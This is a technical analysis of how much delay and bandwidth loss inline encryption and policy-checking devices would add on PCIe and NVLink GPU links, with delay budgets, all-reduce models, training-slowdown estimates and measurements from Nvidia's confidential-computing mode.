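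Gen6 adds error correction to these steps. The correction bytes cover a whole 256-byte flit, so the receiver has to collect all of it before it can repair anything. Das Sharma (2022), in *PCIe 6.0 Specification*, gives this wait as 2 nanoseconds on a x16 link and 32 on a single lane. Correcting the flit and checking the result adds less than 2 nanoseconds. The 10-nanosecond limit for sender and receiver together applies only to the delay that Gen6 adds to Gen5's.

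For most traffic, Gen6's higher speed saves more time than the wait adds. In Das Sharma's table for x16 links, a read request, which carries no data, takes 1.1 nanoseconds instead of 0.4. But a packet with 256 bytes of data takes 3.1 instead of 4.4, and one with 4,096 bytes takes 33 instead of 65.

The stronger error-correcting codes used in ordinary networks take about 100 nanoseconds because the decoder's delay grows exponentially with the number of errors it can repair. The PCIe Gen6 code repairs one burst of up to 3 bytes per flit, and anything worse triggers a replay.

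### How fast can the cipher be?

A typical AES-GCM engine would add at least 14 nanoseconds at 1 GHz, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Latency Considerations of IDE Deployment on CXL Interconnects*. That matches one clock cycle for each of the cipher's 14 rounds. The article estimates that this could increase the delay of a CXL link by 40% or more.

Nearly all of those 14 nanoseconds are avoidable. Because the cipher works on a counter, a device that knows the next nonce can run all 14 rounds before the packet arrives. It stores the result, called the keystream, and combines it with the data using a single XOR. The XOR fits into a clock cycle the chip needs anyway, which is why makers can advertise encryption that adds zero cycles. Neustadter (2022), in *Secure High-Speed Interfaces with Ultra Low Latency Encryption & Authentication*, gives "as low as 0 cycles" for Synopsys's modules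 on CXL's memory protocols. Secure-IC lists the same figure for its CXL engine.

Decryption can be just as fast if the receiver can predict the nonce. This is easy on PCIe, because both ends count the same packets in the same order. It is harder on NVLink, where a sender in Petrie and Aarne's design uses one key for all its receivers. If the sender also used one counter, each receiver would get only some of the numbers and could not predict the next one. The designers could avoid this by keeping a separate count for each destination and including the destination in the nonce. Packets that one GPU copies to many others would need their own counts.

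The receiver also does not know which GPU will send the next packet, so it has to keep keystream ready for all of them. On one NVLink 5 link, a packet with 256 bytes of data and a 16-byte header takes 5.4 nanoseconds to arrive. Because the engine takes 14 nanoseconds to produce keystream, the device needs enough ready for three packets from each of 71 senders. Over 18 links, this takes about 1 MB of memory. If a prediction fails, the device can still decrypt the packet but has to wait the full 14 nanoseconds.

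The tag depends on the encrypted data, so no device can calculate it in advance, but the device can do most of the calculation as the data arrives. After the last block, only one multiplication, one XOR and a comparison are left. At 1 GHz, 1 to 4 nanoseconds should be enough for these steps.

### Forwarding at once or holding

Checking the tag takes only a few nanoseconds, but waiting for all the data it covers can take much longer. To be sure that no altered data gets through, the device must hold the first byte until the last one is in. If *L* is the amount of data under one tag and *R* is the speed of the link, the wait is

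t = *L* / *R*

The table gives this wait in nanoseconds, calculated from the raw link speeds and counting only the data in the packets.

| Data under one tag | PCIe Gen5 x16 | PCIe Gen6 x16 | One NVLink 5 link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 bytes | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| 2,048 bytes (eight packets of 256) | 32 | 16 | 41 |
| 4,096 bytes | 64 | 32 | 82 |

NVLink is by far the fastest connection, but it has the longest waits because each packet travels over only one of the GPU's 18 links, at 50 GB/s. On NVLink 6, the wait for 4,096 bytes would not change at the announced speed and would be 98 nanoseconds at the reduced speed.

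Short packets with one tag each reduce the wait but use more of the link's bandwidth. With 256 bytes of data per packet, going from one tag per eight packets to one per packet cuts the wait on Gen6 from 16 nanoseconds to 2, but raises the share of the link used by tags and markers from 2.0% to 5.6%. A training job that moves large arrays would probably benefit more from the extra bandwidth than from saving 14 nanoseconds.

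The sending device does not have to hold outgoing packets if it shares a tamper-proof enclosure with the accelerator and the accelerator does not encrypt its own link. These packets reach the device without a tag, so it can read the header, which comes first, and decide whether the destination is allowed before most of the data has arrived. It then encrypts the data as it streams through and appends a tag at the end, so only the receiving device has to hold the packet.

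A device that blocks packets based on their data may not recognise a forbidden packet until the last byte arrives. It can hold every packet until then, or it can forward at once and spoil a forbidden packet by sending a wrong tag. PCIe similarly lets a cut-through switch mark a damaged packet as invalid after it has started sending it. A receiver that follows the rules will reject a spoiled packet, but a dishonest receiver that has the key can ignore the tag and read the data, so spoiling works only between trusted devices.

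Another option is to let the packet through and stop everything after it. PCIe's link encryption works somewhat like this. According to SemiWiki, the result of the tag check determines whether a protected stream counts as secure or insecure. For an inline device, the amount of data that escapes is the connection's speed multiplied by the device's reaction time. A device that cuts off an NVLink 5 GPU after 100 nanoseconds lets through up to 90 KB, and one that takes a millisecond lets through up to 900 MB.

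Whether that is acceptable depends on what the device is meant to prevent. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, takes up 500 GB, so a thief would get less than 0.2% of it in that millisecond. Forwarding immediately therefore seems good enough for protecting weights, provided the device can detect repeated small thefts. A command that starts a forbidden program may fit into a single packet, so a device meant to stop such commands has to hold them. Since commands make up a tiny part of the traffic, it could hold only those and forward everything else immediately.

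### The delay budget

The table adds up the delay, in nanoseconds, from each stage of one pass through a device on PCIe Gen6 x16. It covers the most demanding case, in which the accelerator already encrypts its link and the device must decrypt, check and re-encrypt each packet. Holding times add to this total.

| Stage | Custom chip | FPGA | Basis for the custom chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiving SerDes, lane alignment | 3.5–6 | 7–24 | Half of a Gen6 retimer, specified by Credo and Microchip |
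| Collecting a flit | 2 | 2 | Specified for PCIe 6.0 |
| Error correction and check | up to 2 | 4–8 | Specified for PCIe 6.0 |
| Packet reassembly and repacking | 18–105 | 36–420 | Calculated from CXL and switch delays |
| Decryption | 0–14 | 0–56 | Makers' figures, with and without prepared keystream |
| Tag check after the last byte | 1–4 | 2–16 | Assumed here, 1–4 cycles |
| Policy lookup | 1–5 | 2–20 | Assumed here, 1–5 cycles |
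| Encryption | 0–14 | 0–56 | Makers' figures, with and without prepared keystream |
| Sending SerDes | 3.5–6 | 7–24 | Half of a Gen6 retimer |
| **Total** | **31–158** | **60–626** | |

The range for packet reassembly comes from subtracting a Gen5 retimer's 10 nanoseconds from the 28 calculated for CXL and from the 115 for Broadcom's Gen5 switches. The 28 and 115 may include a little work counted elsewhere in the table, so the totals may be slightly high. Packet reassembly still adds by far the most delay of any stage. If the keystream is prepared in advance, decryption, tag check and encryption together take 1 to 4 nanoseconds, less time than a signal needs to cross a metre of cable. If the accelerator sends unencrypted data, skipping decryption would save nothing at the low end and at most 14 nanoseconds at the high end.

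The policy lookup is quick only if it is simple. A list of permitted destinations fits next to the link logic, and the device can read it in one or two cycles. A table too large for the chip would have to be stored in external memory, where a single access can take 100 nanoseconds.

Software is too slow to check every packet, but it can check larger operations. *NCCLbpf* (2026) adds policy checks to NCCL, Nvidia's software library for collective operations, and measures about 30 nanoseconds for each table lookup on a server processor. The most complex policy it tests adds 130 nanoseconds per call, and a program makes only one call for an entire collective operation, which may move many megabytes. NVLink 5 carries 3.3 packets per nanosecond in each direction, so doing one 30-nanosecond lookup for every packet would take about 100 processor cores per direction.

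The FPGA column is an estimate. It assumes that an FPGA needs as many clock cycles as a custom chip but runs at 250 to 500 MHz instead of 1 GHz, so everything except the wait for a flit takes two to four times as long. Earlier prototypes ran even slower. *Enabling Privacy-Preserving, Compute- and Data-Intensive Computing using Heterogeneous Trusted Execution Environment* (2019) describes a security controller that manages the work a host sends to four GPUs over PCIe. The prototype used an FPGA with logic running at 100 MHz, at which 14 rounds of AES take 140 nanoseconds.

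Some newer FPGAs include fixed cipher circuits, so AES doesn't have to be built from slower configurable logic. Intel's *Symmetric Cryptographic Accelerator Hard IP User Guide* (2025) lists two such blocks per chip. They support up to 1,024 channels and switch between them without delay, so they could handle a separate key for every sender in a 72-GPU rack. The packet logic would still be slow, and it accounts for most of the total delay.

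A delay of about 100 nanoseconds per pass is a sensible planning figure for a first custom chip on PCIe. Broadcom's packet-handling chips achieve close to this, and a signal takes about as long to travel 20 metres of cable. PCIe already tolerates delays of this size, since two retimers at the Gen6 limit would add about 120 nanoseconds.

### What is unknown about NVLink

The budget for NVLink has the same stages, but Nvidia has not published the details needed to fill in several of them. The largest gap is error correction, which links with four signal levels usually need, as Finn explains in *NVLink, NVSwitch, and all that*. Correction would add about 2 nanoseconds if NVLink uses a light code like that of PCIe 6.0, but about 100 if it uses a strong code like those of ordinary networks, which would raise the upper end of the budget from 158 to 256 nanoseconds. Ethernet's usual code has blocks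 of 5,440 bits, which would take 13.6 nanoseconds just to arrive on one NVLink 5 link.

Whether the device works at all could also depend on other unknowns. A GPU may time out if the switch doesn't reply within a fixed period during start-up or after a damaged packet, and an outsider cannot tell how much extra delay would cause this. NVLink may have its own limit on chips in the middle of a link. The device would also have to keep packets in whatever order the GPU and the switch rely on. On NVLink 6, both sides of the device would also have to tune echo cancellation when the link starts.

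Nvidia does not give the delay of the existing link in nanoseconds either. It says that the delay from one GPU's memory to another's over NVLink 6 is a third of that of alternatives based on off-the-shelf Ethernet, which is not enough to calculate the delay of the link or its switch. For comparison, Finn reports a port-to-port delay of 250 nanoseconds for Tomahawk Ultra, an Ethernet switch chip that Broadcom designed to compete with NVSwitch. An inline device at the upper end of the NVLink budget would add about as much delay as that switch.

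### Compared with measured delays

Each accelerator has its own device, so data going from one GPU to another passes through two devices. On NVLink this adds 62 to 512 nanoseconds one way. A message between a GPU and its host passes through one device, which adds 31 to 158 nanoseconds on PCIe Gen6, or 60 to 626 with an FPGA.

These delays are small compared with the time GPU communication already takes. *NCCLbpf* measured about 32 microseconds for small messages among eight B300 GPUs, which use NVLink 5. One trip through two devices would add 0.2% to 1.6% to that. In the same paper, a software plugin that does nothing added 1.3 microseconds, more than twice the highest estimate for the two devices. For an all-reduce of 128 megabytes, which took about 394 microseconds, one trip through both devices would add at most 0.13%. An operation in which GPUs repeatedly wait for each other incurs the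 delay at every step, so its total delay can be several times higher.

Older measurements help separate the link's delay from the software's. *Evaluating Modern GPU Interconnect* (2019) timed the shortest messages on a machine with two GPUs. A message took about 13 microseconds to reach the other GPU over PCIe and 8 over NV-SLI, a bridge that uses NVLink. A GPU took about 5 microseconds to access its own memory in the same test, so the links accounted for only about 8 and 3 microseconds. Two custom devices on the PCIe path would add at most 0.3 microseconds, or 4% of that link's 8 microseconds. On the path from host to GPU, confidential computing already adds microseconds to some transfers, far more than an inline device would.

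Software overhead is shrinking, though, so the device accounts for a growing share of the delay. *Every Microsecond Matters* (2026) presents faster all-reduce programs for GB200 racks and compares them with a measured lower bound for the hardware. Suppose reading a few bytes from another GPU's memory takes 1 microsecond without inline devices. If the request and the reply each pass through two devices, they add between 124 nanoseconds and about 1 microsecond in total, so the read takes between 12% longer and about twice as long.

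Programmers could halve the delay an inline device adds by sending data to the GPU that needs it, instead of having that GPU request it. NVSHMEM, an Nvidia library for direct access to other GPUs' memory, supports both methods. A request ("get") has to cross the link in both directions before the data arrives, while a send ("put") crosses it once. *Demystifying NVSHMEM* (2026) times the two operations separately on B200 GPUs. Running the same tests with an inline device would measure how much delay it adds to each.

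## How do delay and lost bandwidth slow training?

An inline device slows training only when accelerators have to wait for the data passing through it. For a 70-billion-parameter model split over eight GPUs, the delay from two devices between each pair of GPUs would lengthen a training step by about 0.25%, and an 11% loss of bandwidth would add almost 3%. If encryption prevented the NVLink switches from adding up data in transit, the same step would take about 12% longer.

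### Delay per step, plus bytes over bandwidth

Engineers usually estimate how long an exchange between GPUs takes with two terms:

T = *s* · α + *D* / *B*

Here *s* is the number of sequential steps, α is the fixed delay of each step, *D* is the number of bytes each GPU sends, and *B* is the bandwidth in one direction. An inline device increases α and may reduce *B*.

The standard example is the all-reduce, an operation that adds up values from all GPUs and gives each of them the sum. A common way to do it is to arrange *N* GPUs in a ring. Each GPU starts with an array of *M* bytes, cut into *N* pieces. In every step, each GPU sends one piece to its neighbour, which adds its own values and passes the result on in the next step. After *N* − 1 steps, every GPU has one piece of the finished sum. It takes another *N* − 1 steps to pass the finished pieces around the ring until every GPU has all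 of them. Each step sends *M*/*N* bytes, so the total time is

T = 2(*N* − 1) · α + 2 · (*N* − 1)/*N* · *M*/*B*

*Understanding and Improving Communication Performance in Multi-node LLM Inference* (Singhania, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula for rings that span several machines. As the ring grows, the bytes per GPU level off at 2*M* but the number of steps keeps rising, so delay matters more in large rings.

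At the planning figure of 100 nanoseconds per device, the two devices between neighbouring GPUs add 200 nanoseconds to each step. An all-reduce on a ring of eight GPUs takes 14 steps, so the devices add 2.8 microseconds to it. On a ring of 72 GPUs it takes 142 steps, so they add 28 microseconds.

In an all-reduce of 64 MB over eight GPUs, each GPU sends 112 MB. That takes 124 microseconds on NVLink 5, so the devices' delay adds about 2%. For 64 KB, sending the bytes takes only 0.12 microseconds, and nearly all the time is delay. Lost bandwidth, by contrast, matters most for large transfers. In *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, Verma and Drean (2026) measured an 11% bandwidth loss for large transfers between Blackwell GPUs with encrypted links. With that loss, the 64 MB all-reduce would take 140 microseconds instead of 124.

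Green, Won and colleagues (2026), in *NUNA*, put the links' delay without the devices at about 1 microsecond for GPUs that share a switch. The table includes this delay in each of the 14 steps. All times are in microseconds, calculated for a ring of eight GPUs on NVLink 5.

| Size of the all-reduce | Time without devices | Added by 200 ns per step | Added by 11% less bandwidth | Total increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
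| 64 KB | 14 | 2.8 | 0.02 | 20% |
| 1 MB | 16 | 2.8 | 0.2 | 19% |
| 10 MB | 33 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 16% |
| 64 MB | 138 | 2.8 | 15 | 13% |
| 1 GB | 1,958 | 2.8 | 240 | 12% |

The total increase is 12% to 20% at every size, but the main cause changes from delay to lost bandwidth at about 12 MB. The device's designers would therefore gain more by cutting delay below that size and by saving bandwidth above it.

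The percentages for small messages depend heavily on the assumed NVLink delay of one microsecond. *Provisioning Networks for AI Supercomputers* (Bonato, Rastegari and colleagues, 2026) gives the delay as a few hundred nanoseconds. If it were 300 nanoseconds, the devices would make the smallest all-reduces 67% longer. Software overhead lowers the percentages. The devices add 2.8 microseconds, which is only 9% of the 32 microseconds that *NCCLbpf* measured for small messages.

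Delay makes up a larger share of the total time on faster links. On NVLink 6 at the reduced speed of 1.5 TB/s each way, sending the data for the 64 MB all-reduce takes 75 microseconds instead of 124, but the devices still add 2.8 microseconds of delay.

### How far the formula can be trusted

The formula overestimates bandwidth. With 1 microsecond per step, it gives 263 microseconds for an all-reduce of 128 MB over eight GPUs, whereas *NCCLbpf* measured about 394. One reason is that GPUs need large messages to fill a link. *Efficient Pre-Training of LLMs via Topology-Aware Communication Alignment* (2025) found that collective operations reached full bandwidth only above about 256 MB, while a plain send from one GPU to another needed about 2 MB. *Demystifying NCCL* (2025) rejected this kind of model as impractical for Nvidia's communication library because too many other factors affect the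 running time.

For large messages, the formula probably overstates the effect of delay. NCCL cuts the data into slices and sends one slice while it is still processing another, so much of the delay overlaps with useful transfers. Bonato and colleagues modelled a ring all-reduce of 128 MiB over 64 GPUs in 16 machines. By the formula, about 30 sequential steps cross between machines, but in their more detailed model only four such messages were on the critical path.

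Programmers can also choose a method with fewer steps, because GPUs joined by NVSwitch don't have to pass data around a ring. *Demystifying NVSHMEM* lists methods for both halves of the all-reduce in which each GPU sends directly to all the others, and the number of synchronisations stays the same however many GPUs take part. If each half took one step, the devices would add 0.4 microseconds to an all-reduce over 72 GPUs, compared with 28 microseconds for a ring.

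Another method, recursive doubling, works well between machines. GPUs swap partial sums in pairs, doubling the distance between partners each round, so 64 GPUs need 6 rounds instead of a ring's 126 steps. Each GPU sends the whole array in every round, so the basic method is wasteful for large arrays. For messages of 128 KB to 2 MB, Singhania and colleagues' version was up to 1.9 times as fast as NCCL on one type of network and up to 3.6 times as fast on another. Better software could recover much of the time lost to an inline device's delay, but it has fewer ways to make up for lost bandwidth because the GPUs still have to exchange the same data.

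### Which kinds of training are sensitive?

Developers split training across GPUs in four main ways, often combining several of them. The examples below use a model with the dimensions of Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers and represents each token as 8,192 numbers. Each batch of work, called a micro-batch, is one text of 8,192 tokens. At 2 bytes per number, each layer passes 134 MB to the next for each micro-batch.

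Tensor parallelism puts the most demand on NVLink. Each GPU holds a slice of every layer's weights and calculates a partial result, and an all-reduce adds up these results. The all-reduce runs twice per layer in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass, or 320 times per micro-batch. The next calculation usually needs the finished sum, so the GPUs have little other work to do while they wait. With eight GPUs, each sends 75 GB per micro-batch.

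These exchanges are frequent, and in training they are also large. Green and colleagues analysed public traces from systems of 2 to 256 GPUs and found that the tensor-parallel runs mostly used operations of around 100 MB. Messages are much smaller when a finished model generates text, because it produces one token at a time. Singhania and colleagues calculate 128 KB per all-reduce for the 70B model with eight prompts at once. Generating a token takes 160 all-reduces, so with a ring of eight GPUs the security devices would add 0.45 milliseconds per token. That is 4.5% of the time per token for a service that gives each user 100 tokens per second. If the GPUs instead sent data directly to each other in two steps, the share would be about 0.6%.

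Mixture-of-experts models pass each token through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Expert parallelism puts these experts on different GPUs, so every GPU sends tokens to many others and later receives the results. If a GPU in a 72-GPU rack sends out 64 MB, each of the other 71 gets about 0.9 MB. All the messages can leave together, so the devices' delay adds only 0.2 microseconds to a transfer that takes about 71 microseconds, while the 11% bandwidth loss adds about 9 microseconds. NVIDIA, which sells NVLink as the solution, warns that a slow or high-latency network can cancel out the gains from expert parallelism in both inference and training. The GPUs do have to wait until the model has assigned tokens to experts before sending them, which limits how early the exchange can start.

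In pipeline parallelism, each GPU holds a group of consecutive layers and passes its results to the next GPU. A GPU in the middle of the pipeline sends 134 MB forward and later 134 MB back, or 0.27 GB per micro-batch. Tensor parallelism sends 280 times as much. An inline device would hardly affect pipeline traffic, because there is little of it and the GPU can start on the next micro-batch while the data is on its way.

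Data parallelism gives each group of GPUs a complete copy of the model and different text to train on. Once per training step, which may include many micro-batches, the copies combine their gradients, the numbers that determine how each weight should change. They can start combining gradients for the last layers while still calculating those for earlier layers, so much of the communication overlaps with computation. For example, training might use 64 copies of the model on eight GPUs each, with 16 micro-batches per training step and one all-reduce for the gradients of each layer. An all-reduce around a ring of 64 GPUs takes 126 communication steps, so the security devices add 25 microseconds per layer, or 2 milliseconds in total, in a training step that takes almost 6 seconds.

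This traffic normally leaves the rack through PCIe and a network card, and the PCIe link has some spare bandwidth. An 800 Gb/s card handles 100 GB/s, while PCIe Gen6 x16 leaves about 118 GB/s for packets. A device on the PCIe link could therefore use about 15% of the link's packet bandwidth before the link became slower than the card.

### One training step in numbers

Tensor parallelism depends most on NVLink, so it is a useful test case. Calculating the slowdown requires the computation and communication times.

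Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight and token, or 3.4 × 10¹⁵ operations for a 70B model and 8,192 tokens. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, measured 1.574 × 10¹⁵ operations per second when a B300 multiplied large matrices of 16-bit numbers. At that speed, eight GPUs need 274 milliseconds. The 320 ring all-reduces take 83.5 milliseconds to transfer the data and another 4.5 milliseconds because of existing delay, so one micro-batch takes 362 milliseconds if communication and computation don't overlap.

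The inline devices' delay adds 0.9 milliseconds (320 × 2.8 microseconds), a slowdown of 0.25%. An 11% bandwidth loss adds another 10.3 milliseconds, or 2.9%. The total slowdown of 3.1% is above Petrie and Aarne's 1–2% for typical scenarios but below their 5% for regulatory requirements.

The bandwidth loss accounts for over 90% of the slowdown, so how the device adds tags matters much more than a few nanoseconds of delay in its circuits. If tags and markers were the only bandwidth loss, and NVLink packets resembled PCIe packets with 256 bytes of data, one tag per packet would give a total slowdown of 1.6%. One tag per eight packets would reduce it to 0.7%.

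The slowdown also depends on how fast the GPUs compute. Real training rarely reaches the speed of a matrix benchmark, and at half that speed the total slowdown falls from 3.1% to 1.8%. If lower-precision arithmetic doubled the benchmark speed but the GPUs still exchanged 16-bit values, the slowdown would rise to 5.0%. Green and colleagues cite work in which communication takes more than 40% of the running time. In such a job, an 11% bandwidth loss alone could slow training by about 5%.

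### Comparison with studies of real workloads

Published studies suggest that most training is insensitive to a small, constant delay. Bonato and colleagues recorded the communication of real jobs and used a mathematical model to calculate how changes to the network between machines would affect each job. They kept the delay and bandwidth within each machine fixed, so their results apply to devices on the path through the network card but not to devices on NVLink.

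The study's largest job trained Grok, a 314-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, on 4,096 GPUs. At high latencies, about 22,500 messages between machines were on the chain that determined the length of a training step. Adding 200 nanoseconds to each would lengthen the 11-second step by 4.5 milliseconds, or 0.04%. Fewer messages should be on that chain at ordinary latencies, so 0.04% is an upper limit within the study's timing model. The model's total running time was within 10% of the measured time. That error is far larger than the estimated slowdown, but the delay would have to be many times higher to matter.

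The result is similar for a smaller job. One training step of Llama 8B on 16 GPUs contained 202 collective operations and took about 842 milliseconds in the model. Even if every operation were a full ring all-reduce of 30 steps and none overlapped with computation, the devices would add only 1.2 milliseconds, or 0.14%.

Bandwidth had little effect on Grok, but for Llama 70B on 128 GPUs, doubling the network speed from 100 to 200 gigabits per second roughly halved the time per step. A job this limited by bandwidth would take about 12% longer if it lost 11% of its bandwidth.

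*TRANSIT* (2026) measured training throughput with network cards running at 400 and at 100 gigabits per second. Training was 1.5 times as fast at the higher speed with a form of data parallelism on 24 GPUs, and 2.4 times as fast when 16 GPUs also used tensor parallelism. If GPUs spend a share *f* of each step waiting for data at the higher speed, cutting the bandwidth to a quarter makes the step 1 + 3*f* times as long, so *f* is 17% in the first case and 47% in the second. An 11% bandwidth loss would then lengthen the steps by 2.1% and 5.8%. These are probably overestimates, because computation can hide part of the delay from a small loss but not from a large one. The 2.9% calculated for NVLink lies between the two estimates.

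*NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (2026) reports that collective operations become highly sensitive to latency once the network exceeds 800 gigabits per second, which is only a ninth of NVLink 5's speed in each direction. This seems to conflict with the results of Bonato and colleagues, but its evidence is a simulation of a single exchange among 256 endpoints, whereas they modelled whole training steps. Most of a step may be computation, so a much slower exchange could have little effect on the step's total time.

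Irregular delays are a bigger risk than constant ones. A device might occasionally hold a packet for much longer than usual, such as when it changes keys or inspects something suspicious. A ring all-reduce over eight GPUs involves 112 messages, even if each piece of data travels as a single message. If one message in a thousand is late, about 11% of these operations contain a late message. A 72-GPU ring involves more than 10,000 messages, so almost every operation contains a late one. *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* reports that queues in busy networks add about 20 microseconds to the slowest messages, which is 100 times the normal delay of two inline devices.

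Bonato and colleagues estimated that Grok's training would slow by no more than 1% if 1% of messages took 250 microseconds instead of 5. But they averaged two predictions, one with every message on time and one with every message late. This average leaves out the case in which thousands of GPUs wait for one late message, so the true slowdown could be considerably larger. A device for large clusters should therefore have a low maximum delay, even if that makes its average delay slightly higher.

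### When the switch does the adding

Nvidia's switches can do the additions in an all-reduce, a feature called SHARP. As Finn explains, each GPU sends its data to the switch once and receives the sum once, which halves the bytes each GPU moves. Moving the data for the 64 MB all-reduce then takes about 71 microseconds instead of 124. The operation also needs fewer steps and leaves the GPUs free to do other work.

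The switch cannot add the GPUs' numbers correctly when they are encrypted, because it cannot read them. Suppose two GPUs send 5 and 3, and the cipher turns them into 12 and 5. The switch would send out their sum, 17. Even a receiver with both keys could not recover the correct sum of 8, because other pairs of encrypted numbers also add up to 17. With the same keys, 10 and 7 might stand for 3 and 1, whose sum is 4. Some ciphers allow addition, but they work on whole numbers, and AI training mostly uses floating-point numbers, which are rounded after each addition. The authentication tags would not match the sum either.

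Confidential computing is a hardware mode that protects data from the machine's operator, partly by encrypting links. In this mode, Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs encrypt NVLink and treat the switch as untrusted. Verma and Drean report that this turns off multicast, which in-switch reduction relies on, so all-reduces fall back to rings or trees. Exchanges that only move data, such as those in expert parallelism, lose little performance.

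On Hopper, the equivalent mode assigns eight GPUs and all four of their switches to one protected virtual machine. NVIDIA says it left out NVLink encryption to improve performance, and that the start-up security check covers both the switches and the GPUs. The switches can therefore read the data they have to add. But in-switch reduction also needs software support, which Hopper users may not have, because the August 2025 release notes (NVIDIA, 2025) list the driver functions for multicast as unsupported in this mode too.

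How much its loss slows real workloads is uncertain. A widely repeated figure is a 61% slowdown for the language model Qwen3.5 397B on SGLang, a program for running such models. It appears in gentic.news' *Blackwell NVLink Breaks Confidential Compute, 61% Regression Reported*, an AI-generated article that attributes it to a GitHub ticket by the cloud company Verda. The article omits the ticket number and test settings, and does not specify whether the 61% is lost throughput or added delay. The ticket could not be traced, so the figure is unsuitable for estimates.

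A slowdown of that size is possible, though. For small messages, going from 2 steps in the switch to 14 in a ring makes an all-reduce take seven times as long. If all-reduces previously took 10% of a job's time, the whole job would take 60% longer. Software may also account for part of the slowdown. Verma and Drean report that Nvidia had to change SGLang because a fast routine required multicast memory and was replaced by a slower one in confidential mode.

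Making each switch a flexHEG device, as Petrie and Aarne propose, would preserve in-switch reduction. The table shows the effect on the 70B training example. It assumes that an in-switch all-reduce takes two trips through the switch and that decryption and encryption there each add 100 nanoseconds per trip.

| Setup | Time per micro-batch (ms) | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| In-switch reduction, no devices | 322 | – |
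| Ring, no devices | 362 | 12% |
| Ring, with devices and 11% less bandwidth | 373 | 16% |
| In-switch reduction in trusted switches, with devices and 11% less bandwidth | 329 | 2% |

Training jobs that split the all-reduce into its two halves and run them at different times would lose less than 12% by giving up in-switch reduction, and would also gain less from trusted switches. When the halves run separately, the switch reduces the traffic in only one direction at a time, and the other direction still has to carry almost the full array. The all-reduce was split this way in most of the tensor-parallel traces that Green and colleagues analysed.

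Trusted switches would also be attractive targets, because each would hold the keys for all the GPUs connected to it. Before sending a switch its key, every device would need proof that the switch is genuine and correctly configured. Blackwell does not yet provide this proof. Yin and Wang found that a customer can verify the GPUs but not the switches' routing tables or the software that manages them. Nvidia makes the switches, so it would have to add both a way to verify them and the encryption circuits.

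## How much slowdown has been measured on encrypted GPU links?

For NVLink, the closest substitute for measurements of an inline security device is data from Nvidia's confidential-computing mode, in which GPUs encrypt their own links. In this mode, large NVLink transfers lose 11% to 18% of their bandwidth, and training steps on eight Blackwell GPUs take 11% to 42% longer. Much of that slowdown probably comes from host software, firmware and the loss of in-switch reduction, and little of it from the cipher. An inline device that researchers built for PCIe slowed language models by at most 5.7%.

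### The bounce buffer

A GPU normally reads data directly from the host's memory, a process called direct memory access (DMA). In confidential mode it cannot do this, because the host processor encrypts the protected virtual machine's memory. Instead, software on the host encrypts the data again with AES-GCM and places it in a shared staging area called the bounce buffer. The GPU fetches this copy and decrypts it. Data returning to the host takes the same route in reverse. Anyone on the machine can read the bounce buffer, but only in encrypted form (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*).

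The detour is slow because an ordinary processor core does the encryption. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) found that one core encrypts at most 13.9 GB/s and that only about one core at a time works for each GPU. Transfers ran at about 10 GB/s. Using 16 threads instead of one did not help, and the speed from host to GPU fell from 10.2 to 5.4 GB/s. At 13.9 GB/s per core, filling a PCIe Gen5 x16 link in one direction would take five cores, or four of the hardware engines described earlier. A Gen6 link would take ten cores or eight engines.

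Verma and Drean measured an even larger drop for "pinned" memory, which the host locks in place so that the GPU can fetch from it directly. Transfer speed on a B300 fell from 55.7 GB/s to between 4 and 11 GB/s. Ordinary memory, which programmers normally avoid for these transfers, fell from 19.2 to 15.0 GB/s and so became faster than pinned memory. Yin and Wang found almost the same drop for sustained transfers, from 55.5 to 11.3 GB/s on a B300 and from 55.3 to 10.0 GB/s on an H200.

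The speed of an encrypted GPU link depends on the number of encrypted channels and the time needed to set up each transfer, as well as on the cipher. When Yin and Wang turned off the processor's AES instructions, the combined speed in both directions fell from 40.4 to 5.5 GB/s. But turning off only the widest and fastest versions of those instructions reduced the speed by only 3.4%, so a faster cipher would not have helped much. Running many processes at once raised the host-to-GPU speed to 34 GB/s, because each process gets its own encrypted channels.

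Slow bulk transfers matter little once a model's weights are in the GPU's memory, but the host still has to send commands across the same boundary. Each kernel launch, in which the host starts a program on the GPU, takes the host a fixed amount of time. Verma and Drean measured 26 microseconds per launch on a B300 in confidential mode, compared with 7.4 normally. The host can queue launches in advance, so this delays the GPU only when kernels finish faster than the host can launch new ones. At its measured speed, the B300 can multiply two matrices with about 2,700 rows and columns each in 26 microseconds, so jobs made up of smaller operations leave it waiting.

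Programmers can avoid most launches by recording a sequence of operations as a "CUDA graph" and replaying it with a single command. Asad and Grunseid tested this with a program that imitates text generation and needs 181 launches per token step. In confidential mode, each step took 2.41 times as long as usual without a graph and 1.04 times as long with one.

### How much slower is NVLink?

Verma and Drean tested machines with eight B300 (Blackwell) or eight H200 (Hopper) GPUs. They ran each job inside a protected virtual machine with confidential mode on, then repeated it with the mode off, keeping the software, model and workload the same. Turning the mode on also turned on the host processor's memory encryption, so the results cover the whole machine, not only its links. Verma and Drean work for Tinfoil, which sells confidential computing. They ran most settings only once, so differences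 of a few percent could be chance.

The two generations make a useful comparison, because only Blackwell encrypts NVLink.

| Measured in confidential mode | Blackwell (NVLink encrypted) | Hopper (NVLink not encrypted) |
|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth kept for large transfers | 89% | 94% |
| Time added to each exchange of up to 1 MB | 10–15 µs | 9–13 µs |

The added time is nearly the same on both, so encryption on the wire cannot be its main cause. Verma and Drean attribute it to setup work that Nvidia's firmware does for each operation between GPUs, though they cannot confirm this because the firmware is closed. Asad and Grunseid found a similar increase on B200 GPUs, where a short write to another GPU took 14.5 microseconds instead of 3.7. They attribute this to NVLink encryption, but the Hopper result makes that unlikely. The increase is also about 770 times the 14 nanoseconds a typical AES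 engine takes.

Kernel launches may explain some of the slowdown. Asad and Grunseid measured about 12 extra microseconds per launch, which is close to the extra time per exchange, and a GPU usually needs a launch to start an exchange. If the two delays have the same cause, CUDA graphs should reduce both.

This fixed delay of 10 to 15 microseconds is 50 to 75 times the 200 nanoseconds that two inline devices would add at the planning figure. On NVLink 5, an extra 12.5 microseconds slows any transfer smaller than about 90 MB more than an 11% bandwidth loss does.

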